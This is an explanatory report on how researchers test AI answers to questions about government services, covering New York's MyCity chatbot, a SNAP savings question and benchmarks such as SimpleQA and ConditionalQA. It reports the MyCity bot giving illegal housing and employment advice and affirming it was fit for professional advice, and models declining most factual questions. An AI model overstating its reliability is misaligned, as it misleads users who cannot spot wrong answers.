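# Testing whether AI gives correct answers to questions about government services

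## Who answers questions about government services, and what a wrong answer costs

A citizen query is a question from a member of the public about government rules, guidance or services that affect them. Someone raising an orphaned child might ask whether there is a benefit for doing so. A new freelancer might ask when their tax return is due, a student from abroad how many hours their visa allows them to work, and a voter who has just moved where to register. People now ask AI systems these questions, and researchers have begun to test how often the answers are correct.

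*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have sought answers to these questions over time. Before the web, they visited or telephoned advice offices. A 2000 study of 27 British advice agencies found that people asked about debt, unemployment and HIV, and in Belfast about terrorism and intimidation. During the 2000s, governments put their guidance on websites, and people learned to find it through search engines. Search engines still brought about two-thirds of the 1 billion visits to the UK government's website, GOV.UK, in 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026). The Service also saw a "noticeable increase" in visits from AI sites, most commonly ChatGPT, but gave no figure. Even a figure would understate the shift to AI, because visit counts miss people who accept a chatbot's answer without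 opening the official page.

### General assistants and government chatbots

Two kinds of AI system now answer citizens' questions about government services. The first includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. These systems use large language models, programs that have learned from a vast body of text to write a fitting reply to almost any question. No government appointed them to explain its rules. The second kind is the government chatbot, which belongs to a public body that chooses the material it draws on and is responsible for its mistakes.

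General assistants have a far wider reach. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, roughly one in four of them daily. In a February Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, which means many people see AI answers without looking for them.

How much of this use concerns government is harder to establish. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% used chatbots for information about the midterm elections, based on an October survey of 5,273 adults. Most of that 8% had asked about candidates or issues, which differs from asking how to vote. In the UK, the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two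 years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it (JUSTICE, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*). Housing, employment, debt, consumer and family problems were common (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Some of these are citizen queries and others are disputes with a shop or an employer, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Trust in language models is higher than these usage figures. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults. On each of five subjects, including public services, elections and legal matters, between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from language models. On most topics, respondents trusted experts and online search more. Both British surveys recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 89% of Enock and Margetts's respondents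 rated their digital skills as good or very good, so the general public may be less trusting.

The largest usage counts for government chatbots come from the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, piloted live chat in 2017 and added automated chatbots in December 2021, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). By June 2025 the IRS listed 11 voice bots and two chatbots. Their sessions grew from over 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025, according to IRS figures in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of more than 70 million interactions for the bots of the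 IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

These totals measure traffic. They probably include older bots that pick from prepared replies, and they don't reveal how many people got a right answer. The IRS itself cannot say: the inspector general found the agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable, as reported by Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

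Governments are nonetheless widening the role of these systems. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, an AI portal to federal services, and the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The portal uses Google's AI to draw on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It only gives information for now, but applications and renewals should follow from 2027 (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Britain opened its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, to users of the government's mobile app in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

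### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-documented failure of a government chatbot began in October 2023, when New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a bot for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked it questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. They published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, and journalists at the business magazine Entrepreneur then tried the bot themselves.

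| Question | MyCity's answer | The rule | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | The Markup |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though some employers can count tips towards the minimum wage | The Markup |
| May a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, since November 2020 | The Markup, Entrepreneur |
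| May a landlord lock a tenant out? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Rosalind Black |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour | Entrepreneur |

The city itself had published at least some of the right answers. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, landlords had been barred since 2008 from turning tenants away over a lawful source of income.

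Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's full answer about tips. The bot cited the city's page on payroll and tip reporting, correctly noted that workers who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and concluded that the employer may "therefore" keep a portion. That conclusion does not follow, and the cited page does not address whether employers may keep tips. An owner who saw the link and the page's official name had more reason to believe the answer.

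The bot's answers to the same question varied, so asking once would not have been a reliable test. It told one Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members then asked the same question, all ten got the opposite answer. The bot made similar errors in other languages.

The city kept the bot online, Offenhartz reported a few days later in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses* (2024). Adams said that staff would fix the problems, and the city added a warning to the page against using the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) records that the bot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take.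 In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and named it as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first report, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

MyCity is weak evidence about how often chatbots give wrong answers. The reporters chose their own questions and did not calculate an error rate. A city spokesperson replied that the bot had given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers, but did not say how many people had used it in total. The models behind today's assistants are also far stronger than those of 2023. The case does show that a city could launch a chatbot because it drew on official sources, and praise it in public, while the bot gave illegal advice on basic points of housing and employment law.

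### Why nobody notices

People ask about a rule because they don't know it, so they have trouble spotting a wrong answer. MyCity's page suggested that users check answers against the links provided, but the bot often gave no links. The page also had a form for reporting inaccuracies, but users could report only the errors they noticed. The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the false information, although the head of a restaurant trade group said that a business owner had told him about mistakes.

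Sometimes the person harmed by a wrong answer never sees it. A landlord who reads in a chatbot's answer that accepting vouchers is optional may turn a tenant away, and the tenant has no way of knowing that a chatbot played a part. Errors about benefits can be even harder to notice. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested several models on questions about UK services, and Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes two of the errors. One model stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who believed this would at least notice the expense, and might find out that the order was unnecessary. Another model gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. It wrongly ruled out anyone who already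 received other benefits for the child. A carer who believes this does not apply, so there is no official decision to question or appeal. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of such errors "likely invisible". Both models were small ones that anyone can download, weaker than the assistants most people use, but a stronger model's mistake would be just as hard to see.

Human advisers might catch some of these mistakes, if people still consult and believe them. But Citizens Advice, the charity that runs many of Britain's advice offices, reports that more people are using and trusting language models and that its own advisers have trouble getting clients to believe them. It reports this in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, a consultation response about money advice.

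### How researchers test the answers

If users rarely notice errors, complaints and satisfaction scores will miss most of them, so someone who knows the right answers has to check the AI's answers. The Markup did this by hand for a few questions. Researchers do it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets them compare AI systems on equal terms. Each question has a reference answer, which is counted as correct. For citizen queries, researchers usually take the reference answer from official guidance, the pages where a government explains its rules to the public.

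Scoring is simple when the system picks from listed options, the format Liu and colleagues chose for their 4,097 questions about services in Canada, the United States and Australia. But real users get paragraphs, and two correct paragraphs may have hardly a sentence in common. People take a long time to read thousands of them, so researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that compares each answer with the reference but can also make mistakes.

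Results also depend on what the system can consult before it answers. In closed-book answering, the model relies on what it learned in training, so if asked for the minimum wage after a recent rise, it may well give the old rate. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches text that seems relevant, and the model writes its answer from that text. If the software fetches last year's page, the answer can match its source and still be wrong. A search agent chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, much as current consumer assistants do, so it may answer without searching at all. A good closed-book score is weak evidence of how the same model will do as a search agent. Liu and colleagues argue that a realistic test has to allow searching, because that is how people now get these answers.

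AI companies and academics already run many benchmarks of general factual accuracy. Building one for government services takes experts and money, and it has to be updated whenever the rules change. That expense would be hard to justify if existing tests already identified the models that answer questions about benefits, tax and visas correctly. They might, since a model that reads an encyclopedia page accurately should also be able to do so with a page about housing benefit. Liu and colleagues doubt it, because the correct answer depends on the country and level of government, and a single false statement can do irreversible harm. Researchers can test this by checking whether models that do well on general factuality tests also answer citizens' questions well.

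## What general factuality benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Whether a general factuality score predicts good answers about benefits or visas depends on what the tests contain. These tests follow a few main designs, which can be compared using one real question about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). SNAP, still widely called food stamps, helps people on low incomes in the United States buy groceries. Someone who has just lost a job might ask, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?"

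Whether someone with savings or other assets qualifies for SNAP depends on where they live. Federal rules limit a household's assets to $3,000, or $4,500 if a member is elderly or disabled. States can drop the limit for most applicants, and 37 states and Washington, DC have done so, according to *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* by Propel, a company that builds tools for people on SNAP. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* includes versions of this question for two states. In both, the asker lost a job two months ago and has had no income since. The expected answer is no in Texas, where every applicant faces an asset limit, and yes in California, where most face none.

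If the person asking hasn't named a state, a useful reply explains that savings don't matter in most of the country, mentions the 13 states where they do, and asks which state they live in.

### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a closed-book test, in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, which cover topics from science to television. One question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question must have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would be rejected because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right. The answer also had to stay the same over time, and writers could not get around this by adding "as of 2023" to a question about a changing fact.

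A second person then answered each question independently. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the pair had found sources on at least two websites. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 questions. The question writers also discarded any question if all four responses from OpenAI's models were correct, so scores were low by design. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly.

A judge model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right and 44.5% of those it attempted, so its score was 2 × 28.9 × 44.5 ÷ (28.9 + 44.5), or 35.0. GPT-4o, which almost never declined, scored 38.4. A model that knows less can therefore score nearly as high as one that knows more by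 declining when it is unsure.

Researchers at Google later found duplicates and wrong answers in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on these, with 55.6. When the researchers let models search, the scores were nearly perfect, so they recommend the test only for measuring what models remember. Developers still use it that way. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new model, lists SimpleQA Verified among its factuality tests.

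*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing more heavily. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so scores run from -100 to 100. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and business. On the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

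The SNAP question would not qualify for SimpleQA, because OpenAI drops a question when its two writers' answers differ, and one might answer for Texas and the other for California. A question about the federal asset limit could qualify, and it would catch a model that gives the wrong figure. But a model could correctly answer "$3,000" and still wrongly tell a Californian not to apply.

Suppose someone added the original question anyway, with "yes" as the reference answer. Under the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, a good reply such as "Which state do you live in?" would get the same grade as "I don't know". The examples in those instructions count a response as not attempted if it asks which Obama the user means or offers several candidates without choosing one.

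Some testers now discourage models from declining to answer. Since August 2026, the research group Epoch AI has told models that "there's no penalty for being wrong" and asked for their best guess (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). Before then, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The new instruction makes it easier to compare what models know, but it would be bad advice for anyone answering a question about benefits.

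Requiring answers that never change excludes much of what people ask governments. SNAP's income limits change every October, and when Propel tested models in February 2025, most gave the previous year's figures. The asset limit also changes. An early post in Propel's series put it at $2,750, and the later study put it at $3,000. Excluding changing facts is common in general benchmarks, and it makes sense for a test that researchers want to reuse for years without rechecking every answer. Wei and colleagues point to an exception, FreshQA, which covers fast-changing knowledge.

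### Checking an answer claim by claim

A longer answer can be partly right, so in *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split each text into atomic claims, single statements that a reader can check separately. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and compared each claim with Wikipedia. A text's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is its average score over the requests it did not decline.

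ChatGPT averaged 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so marking whole sentences would have lost a lot of detail. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search, scored 71%. Claims late in a text were less accurate than early ones, so Min and colleagues warned that short answers alone may not show how factual a model is.

Paying people to check the claims cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version in which a language model does the splitting and checking. Its scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. The models in that study are now obsolete, but *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds the method with open models, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses a test set that draws some of its prompts from FActScore's biographies.

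Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind FActScore: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because Wikipedia's articles about people meet these conditions fairly well. They caution against using the score where facts are nuanced or sources often conflict.

None of the three holds for SNAP. When Propel asked GPT-3.5 its question, the model replied that $10,000 in the bank "may make you ineligible" because the programme has asset limits. That reply contains about two claims, both true, so it would probably score 100% on FActScore. But a reader in one of the 37 states without a general asset limit would conclude that applying was pointless. The reply misleads by omission, which FActScore does not measure. Min and colleagues give a similar example, a biography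 of Mary I of England that is accurate in every statement but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen.

Equal weighting causes a different problem. Suppose an answer to a Californian contains nine correct statements about SNAP's history and application process and one false statement, that the person's savings make them ineligible. The method would catch the false statement but still score the answer 90%, even though that statement is the only one the person is likely to act on.

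The 2024 method SAFE adapted FActScore by checking claims through web searches. A search engine may find a page for each claim in a long answer, even when no single reference page covers them all. As Majithia and colleagues explain, SAFE also introduced F1@K, a score that accounts for the number of supported claims in an answer, so a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence. But counting facts is a poor way to tell whether an answer includes the necessary one. *FactAlign* (2024), which followed SAFE's procedure, added an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible and set the target at 100 supported facts. A long answer about SNAP could come close to that target without mentioning that the asset limit depends on the state.

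SAFE also relies on ordinary web sources being good enough to settle a claim, which seems reasonable for general topics. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and got similar results, with correlations of 0.93 between the two methods' counts of supported claims and 0.82 between their counts of unsupported claims. For SNAP, two reliable sources can lead to opposite verdicts. A federal page says there is an asset limit, while a California page says most applicants face none. A checker can't tell which page applies to the claim "you are not eligible" unless the claim comes with the applicant's state. According to Propel, many websites also give confusing or contradictory information about the limit.

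Majithia and colleagues considered both methods for their test of UK services and rejected parts of each. They ruled out open web search because they regard GOV.UK as the only authority on their questions, and information on other sites may be false or out of date. They also decided not to compare answers with whole GOV.UK pages, because these often contain different instructions for different readers, and a judge model would have to work out which ones applied to the person asking before marking an answer. Instead, they prepared a reference answer to each question and checked claims against it.

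### Staying within a supplied document

Google's FACTS Grounding supplies the source, so models do not have to search for one. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a request that calls for a long answer. Judge models first reject any answer that does not address the request, then fail any that contains even one claim the document does not support.

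*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 1,719 prompts and that Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early ranking with 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the updated test with 74.2%. Google had changed the judges and their instructions between the two rankings, so the lower score does not show that models got worse.

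This design measures groundedness, which is whether the source supports the answer, but not whether the source is the right one. A model given the federal rules on SNAP assets and the SNAP question can pass with the answer that the limit is $3,000 and $10,000 is too much. That answer is wrong for most Californians, because California has dropped the limit for most applicants. An answer that includes this fact fails, because the federal document does not support it.

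The test would catch a model that invents an exception, misreads the dollar figure, or draws an unsupported conclusion like MyCity's about tips. This makes it more relevant than a memory test to a government chatbot that works from chosen pages. However, Google told its prompt writers to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or logical reasoning, and applying a rule with several exceptions to one person's circumstances often takes both.

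Cheng and colleagues combine FACTS Grounding with three other tests. One of these, FACTS Search, consists of difficult questions that models answer using a search engine, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Reviewers removed questions that had more than one possible answer or whose answers might change within five years. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the suite does not cover fast-changing information.

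Another test in the suite, on questions about images, has a scoring method better suited to the SNAP question. Annotators list the essential facts for each answer, and a response has to cover them without contradicting them. If the list for the SNAP question included the fact that most states have no limit, GPT-3.5's reply would fail. General benchmarks therefore already have a way to penalise harmful omissions, but they lack questions about government services and people who know the rules well enough to say which facts are essential.

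### Do general scores predict public-service scores?

General tests often rank models differently. Of the 15 models in the FACTS suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on grounding and 13th on search, while OpenAI's o3 was 14th on grounding and fourth on search. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation between the suite's memory and search tests is 0.23. Anyone using a general score to predict performance on citizen queries therefore has to choose which score to use.

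Researchers do not appear to have compared general and public-service rankings directly, so the comparison has to rely on models that happen to appear in separate reports. These seven allow a rough one:

| Model | General score | Public-service score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 (SimpleQA) | 48% (Propel's SNAP test) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 (SimpleQA) | 68% (Propel's SNAP test) |
| o1 | 44.8 (SimpleQA) | 76% (Propel's SNAP test) |
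| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 (SimpleQA) | 80% (Propel's SNAP test) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.786 (Majithia and colleagues) |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9 (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.787 (Majithia and colleagues) |
| o3 | 51.9 (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.810 (Majithia and colleagues) |

The four models that Propel tested rank in the same order on SimpleQA and Propel's test, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. This is some evidence that general scores predict performance. But the four range from a small, cheap model to one of the strongest of its time, and almost any test would put them in roughly that order. The SimpleQA scores for Claude and o1 are also for slightly earlier versions than the ones Propel tested. Propel's test had only 25 questions, so o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by one question. The older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored 80%.

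The pattern weakens among the three models from the UK test, which are closer in ability. Their scores differ by 17 points on SimpleQA Verified but by only 0.024, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the UK questions. Majithia and colleagues gave each model a sample of 500 questions, so a gap that small could easily be chance. When they added three example answers to the prompt, o3 dropped from first of the three to last.

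Newer models' rankings on general benchmarks also match their rankings on government services only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro led an earlier version of AA-Omniscience with a score of 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and also came first among the ten models Liu and colleagues tested on government services. Gemini 3 Flash had the third-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but came fifth in the government test. That test allowed models to search, but Gemini 3 Flash rarely did, which may explain some of the difference.

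Claude Haiku 4.5's general factuality score was consistent with its result on one public-service test but not another. It declined 82% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified under Epoch AI's earlier method, so it answered at most 18% correctly. That would predict a poor result on public-service questions, and Liu and colleagues did find it last of ten models. In the UK test, however, it had the highest average score of 11 models and declined only 0.38% of the questions.

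The two public-service tests differ in format as well as country. Liu and colleagues let models search and gave credit only for choosing exactly the right options from a list. Majithia and colleagues had models write answers without search and scored the claims in them. Haiku's answers in that test were unusually long. These format differences may affect rankings as much as the subject does. A fair comparison would put general and public-service questions to the same models in the same format, with the same access to search.

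A study comparing general and public-service scores would also need to include many models. If researchers tested ten and found a rank correlation of 0.6 between the two scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.1 to 0.9, which covers everything from no relationship to a very close one. With 20 models, it would still run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, although models from one company share much of their training data and methods. Including some very weak models will produce a high correlation, even if general scores are a poor guide to public-service scores among the strong models that an agency would consider.

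If a general benchmark ranked models in nearly the same order as a test of government questions, it would help an agency choose a model, but the agency still wouldn't know whether the best one was good enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on both AA-Omniscience and the government test by Liu and colleagues, but it got 22% of the government questions wrong.

### The case that general progress is enough

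Answering a question about benefits takes skills that are useful in almost every subject, such as remembering a rule, noticing an exception and recognising that the answer depends on something the person has not said. If developers keep improving these skills, models may learn to answer benefits questions correctly without developers ever looking at one, and a specialised test could be out of date soon after experts finish it.

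Scores on general factuality benchmarks have risen quickly. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score then rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 44 with GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

The best evidence that this progress extends to public services is Propel's study of the $10,000 question. In August and September 2025, Dave Guarino asked the question in identical words to 44 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released over about 18 months. The oldest, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, tended to suggest that the person was probably not eligible, and often told them to call their local office. Models from mid-2024 mentioned that some states had dropped the limit, but were vague and sometimes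 gave old figures. The best of the newest models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, explained that the answer depends on the state and named the 13 states that still have limits. Some added that Nebraska's limit is $25,000, so someone with $10,000 could still qualify there.

This result is substantial because the models improved on two things that SimpleQA and FActScore leave out, a rule that varies by place and an omission that can mislead. The change also matters to the person asking, who is more likely to apply after reading "probably, depending on your state" than "probably not." General scores would have been a poor guide to which models improved. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 50, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 28, below GPT-4o.

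A single question can show that a particular mistake has become less common, but it can't provide an error rate. A model that answers 70% of such questions correctly has a 70% chance of passing one picked at random, so a pass is weak evidence that it will get the next one right. Testing 44 models doesn't help, because they all answered the same question.

Propel had also published the question and its answer in an earlier post, partly to help developers improve their models. A model could learn that answer without getting better at applying similar rules. There is no evidence that this happened, but a test with a single published question can't rule it out. Propel used Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse and check the responses, and the study lists that model among the best. The risk of bias seems modest, because anyone can check whether a reply names the right 13 states.

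Propel had earlier run Texas and California versions of the question on fewer models, with less encouraging results. Models had to answer yes, no or refuse. On the Texas question, newer models did no better than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, while Gemini 2.0 Flash passed. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini also passed, but every OpenAI model either failed the California question or refused to answer it. A model that wrongly applies the asset limit to every state will still get Texas right, so only the California question can reveal the error. Propel's later study did not repeat these two questions, so it does not show whether the newest models apply the rule correctly when told the state.

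The models of early 2025 also struggled with other questions. Propel asked when someone on SNAP in California must report income from a new job, given a detail from their paperwork, and only o1 chose the right option. Several models answered incorrectly when asked whether a drug conviction affects eligibility in South Carolina. Current models may well get these questions right.

The remaining errors may mostly involve rules that few people write about. A reader commenting on Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, the newsletter version of the study, said models still seemed to get wrong whether someone can become a foster parent if a vet considers their dog too old for a rabies vaccine. The answer depends on each state's licensing rules and vaccination exceptions. The reader doubted that all of these were online, and even a stronger model can't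 recall or find a rule that nobody has published.

Even if general progress eventually solves most of these problems, someone has to test models to find out when it has. Propel knew that models had improved on asset limits because it asked old and new models the same SNAP question and knew the correct answer in each state. It advises others to rerun their own test questions whenever new models come out, since models may get a question wrong today and right in three or six months.

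## Questions that leave out what the answer depends on

Propel's question about $10,000 in savings leaves out the person's state, although the answer depends on it. Real questions have gaps like this because people who don't know that states can drop the asset limit have no reason to mention theirs, and people who do know probably need less help.

A condition is a fact about the asker that decides whether an answer applies to them. Benefits, visas and taxes come with many conditions, such as age, immigration status, income, who else lives in the household and when something happened. People leave out conditions they have never heard of and include details that don't matter.

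An AI system can assume the missing facts, which produces a short answer that is wrong for some people who might ask the question. It can also give each possible answer and explain when it applies. That works for asset limits, where the states fall into two main groups, but a reply covering every combination of income, household and immigration status would be too long to read. Or the system can ask for the missing facts, which helps only if the person knows them and stays to answer.

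### Giving every answer and its conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) turned 652 pages from the UK government's website into a reading test that requires the second approach. UK residents hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Each worker saw only a page's table of contents and opening section, so they could not build the question around the answer. They imagined a situation in which they would want to read the page, then wrote down the situation and a question. A second group read the full pages. For each question, they wrote every answer that might apply and marked the passages containing any conditions that the situation had left open.

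In the paper's main example, Ann lives in the UK, her husband has died of cancer, and she needs help to give him a decent funeral. Can she get a Funeral Expenses Payment? The page requires a close enough relationship with the person who died. Ann was his wife, so the scenario settles that point, but it leaves others open. The reference therefore contains two answers:

| Answer | Condition |
|---|---|
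| Yes | Ann is arranging a funeral in the UK |
| No | Another close relative of her husband, such as a parent or sibling, is in work |

This pair is more useful to Ann than a plain yes, but it doesn't fully settle her case. Both conditions are true if she arranges a funeral in Leeds and her husband's brother has a job. The page says only that she "might not" get the payment in that situation, where the reference has a simple no.

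To score a reply, the marking program matches the model's answers to the reference answers in whichever way gives the highest total. Each matched pair earns:

answer match × F1 of the conditions

The answer match is 1 if the two answers have the same text and 0 if they don't. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference and the share of the reference's conditions that the model gave. The program adds up the pairs' scores and divides by the number of reference answers, n. If the number of answers the model gives, m, is greater than n, the program also multiplies the result by e^(1 − m/n), so a model can't score well by listing every possible answer.

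If a model tells Ann only "yes", it scores 1/2 for answers alone because it has given one of the two correct answers. It scores 0 when conditions also count, because it gave none. On that second measure, "Yes, if the funeral is in the UK" scores 1/2. Adding an unnecessary condition to that reply lowers F1 to 2/3 and the score to 1/3. A reply must give both answers and both conditions to score 1.

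The rule also gives a model no credit for an answer if the model names a condition and the reference answer has none. This often applies, because 2,475 of the 3,278 answerable questions need no conditions.

As a result, the best scores in 2021 came from systems that never named a condition. FiD, the strongest of the three systems that Sun and colleagues trained, scored 44.4% for answers alone and 35.0% when conditions also counted. When the researchers adjusted the other two to name more conditions, those systems gained a little on questions with conditional answers and lost far more on the rest. People who tried 80 of the questions scored 82.6% and 73.3% on the same two measures. But they scored only 48.3% on questions with conditional answers when conditions counted, so part of the difficulty is probably agreeing on which conditions to list.

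### Have newer models improved?

The 2021 systems are long obsolete. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, published in November, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave three current low-cost models 285 of the questions, along with the full page for each question.

| System | Answers alone | Answers with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FiD (2021) | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.9% | 35.3% |
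| Gemma 4 31B | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| People (2021) | 82.6% | 73.3% |

Haiku beat FiD by 14 points on answers alone, but its lead disappeared when the scoring included conditions. The comparison is rough because FiD had trained on the dataset's own questions, which could have taught it when the annotators tended to list a condition. Stronger current models might also do better than these three. The scores don't show whether Haiku missed real conditions, which would hurt Ann more, or added some that the annotators thought unnecessary.

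GPT-6 Luna and Gemma scored low partly because of formatting problems, which left 24 and 53 questions respectively without a usable answer. Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as zero. The benchmark's official marking program skips them, which would have given Gemma 58.0% for answers alone. Skipping them also means a model can raise its average by failing to answer questions it would get wrong.

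Xiao and Cai also found a faulty reference answer. Lucy has a grievance meeting at work, and the question is who can accompany her, other than a colleague or her union representative, if her employer's HR policy allows it. The page adds a family member and a Citizens Advice worker. But the reference answer also lists the colleague and the union representative, whom the question had ruled out, and makes the Citizens Advice worker conditional on HR policy, although the question had already assumed that HR agreed. Under the scoring formula, a model that named the right two people and no conditions would get a quarter of the marks. Xiao and Cai chose which cases to examine, so their audit doesn't give an error rate for the dataset, but some of the gap between current models' scores and a perfect score is probably due to errors in the benchmark.

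Other results also suggest that conditional questions are harder. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 271 of the questions, using a different score and seven ways of supplying or presenting information. Every model scored lower on conditional questions than on yes/no questions with every method. In its best overall result, GPT-4o scored 83.1 on yes/no questions and 48.9 on conditional ones. Guessing helps more on yes/no questions, which explains some of the difference. But GPT-4o's yes/no score rose from 83.1 to 88.7 when the researchers removed the yes/no questions with more than one valid answer.

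Questions on other subjects can be incomplete too. Sun and colleagues point out that AmbigQA, a general dataset, includes the question "When was the Harry Potter movie released?", which doesn't say which film. Adding the film's title fixes that question, but they consider it impractical to rewrite a question about a public policy so that it covers every condition. They chose government pages for ConditionalQA because the rules are complicated but ordinary people can understand them, not because they wanted a specialist test. A developer could therefore use it to measure a general skill, and a model that improved at it should also get better at reading insurance policies or university regulations.

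A model gets no credit on ConditionalQA for asking a clarifying question, such as asking Ann whether her husband's relatives work. ShARC, a dataset from 2018, does include clarifying questions, but its reference answers are sometimes inconsistent about when to ask them. Xiao and Cai found two questions in the development set with the same rule, scenario and conversation so far, but the reference answer is "No" for one and a clarifying question for the other. They found no such conflicts among ShARC's 8,276 test questions, so its test scores are probably little affected.

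### Simulated conversations about SNAP

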